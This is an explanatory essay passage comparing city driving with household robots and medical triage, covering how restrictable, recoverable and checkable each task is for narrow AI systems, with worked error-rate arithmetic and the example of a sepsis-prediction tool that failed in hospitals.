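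Their comparison helps explain why driving took so long. Waymo's record shows that a system without general intelligence can drive safely in a restricted area, but four features of driving made this much easier. A company can choose the streets and the weather. A car can usually stop when its software can't determine what to do. Feedback is fast, since a recording shows within seconds whether the software correctly predicted what other drivers did. And a person can guide the car remotely.

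Driving was hard because errors can kill and a car that has misjudged a gap cannot try again. The table compares city driving with household robots and medical triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care).

| | City driving | Home robot | Medical triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can its makers restrict the task? | Yes, by street, speed and weather | By chore, but homes differ | Only partly, since patients arrive unsorted |
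| Is there a safe stop? | Usually | Usually, unless it is holding something hot or heavy | Yes, a nurse can take over |
| Is feedback fast? | Yes | For breakages, yes | No |
| Is help on call? | Yes, but too slow for emergencies | Yes, often from the owner | Yes, in a hospital |
| How costly are errors? | Often very | Mostly not very | Often very |
| Is there time to retry? | Seldom | Usually | Until the patient leaves |

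A system can stop safely or call for help only if it notices that it is in trouble. Rabanser and colleagues call this ability predictability, and treat it as separate from how often a system succeeds. The traffic break on Interstate 280 showed what can happen when a system lacks it.

### A robot in the home

A robot doing household chores can usually retry after a mistake, an important advantage for narrow systems that driving rarely offers. Suppose that clearing a table takes 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. It will finish without a mistake in only 61 per cent of attempts. If it notices each failure and can repeat the step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99.99 per cent of the time and the whole job 99.5 per cent. Retrying doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as breaking a glass.

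Restricting a home robot to familiar surroundings is harder than restricting a car. Waymo can map a city once and use the map in thousands of cars, but a robot maker's customers each have a different kitchen and rearrange it. But a robot that stays in one home sees the same rooms every day, so it could learn them well. It can also usually stop safely, except during tasks such as lifting an elderly person out of a bath.

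Vision is likely to cause many problems in other open-ended tasks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning tasks. Perception errors accounted for 53 per cent, and failures to infer something the picture only implied accounted for 41 per cent. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason, so a second model would be a weaker check on the first than a buyer might hope.

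Models do better on some of the spatial judgements a robot needs. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6 per cent of questions about which objects lay within a given distance, compared with 71.3 per cent for people, although the people were given different questions. A robot also has to use its hands, which neither test measures. In *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026), Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, warns that even a robot that seems as attentive as a dog is much harder to build than most people imagine.

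Narrow systems could therefore probably do a fixed list of chores in a home they have learned, with the owner there to help. The Roomba already does one of these chores, vacuuming. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test that Chollet cites from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is much harder because the robot has neither a familiar home nor an owner to help. Caring for a toddler or a frail adult is harder still, because errors are as serious as on the road and the person keeps creating new situations.

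### Medical triage

Triage seems to suit narrow software in some ways, since it ends in one of a few categories and doctors can take over at any point. But restricting the software to certain cases is harder in triage than in driving, where a car's location settles whether it is on a permitted street. If a hospital allows its software to handle only minor dental complaints, someone must first do part of the triage by deciding that a patient's problem really is dental, because jaw pain can also be a sign of a heart attack.

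Feedback is also much worse than in driving. If the software wrongly sends a patient home, the hospital may never find out, because the patient may go to another hospital or get better by luck. Records of past patients can mislead too. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool that Epic, a medical-records company, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

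IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that automation moves human error from the person doing the task to the people writing the code. Epic's error is an example. A mistake in the code can stay hidden for a long time, and every hospital that buys the tool gets it.

How dangerous such mistakes are depends on what the software may decide. Suppose 1,000 patients come in and 20 have a dangerous condition. A tool that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the others will raise 117 alarms, of which 98 are false, and miss one patient. If the tool can only move people up the queue, the missed patient still sees a nurse as usual. The main drawbacks are the extra work for nurses and a longer wait for everyone else. A roadworks feed that can close a lane but never open one limits the software in the same way. Narrow systems with this limit could each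 check for one condition, such as stroke or sepsis.

Sending a patient home is a different kind of decision. To judge that the patient can safely wait, the software has to rule out every dangerous condition, including medicine's long tail of rare conditions and common ones with unusual symptoms. A general-purpose model covers far more of these conditions than a sepsis detector does. But it would also have to classify the patient the same way whether they report "tightness" or "pressure", and Kelly and colleagues found that models can still get close variants of easy questions wrong.

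The arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths also applies here. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software wrongly sends home fewer than one patient in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 such decisions without an error. At 100 patients a day that would take ten months, and staff would have to trace every patient afterwards to confirm that none was sent home wrongly.
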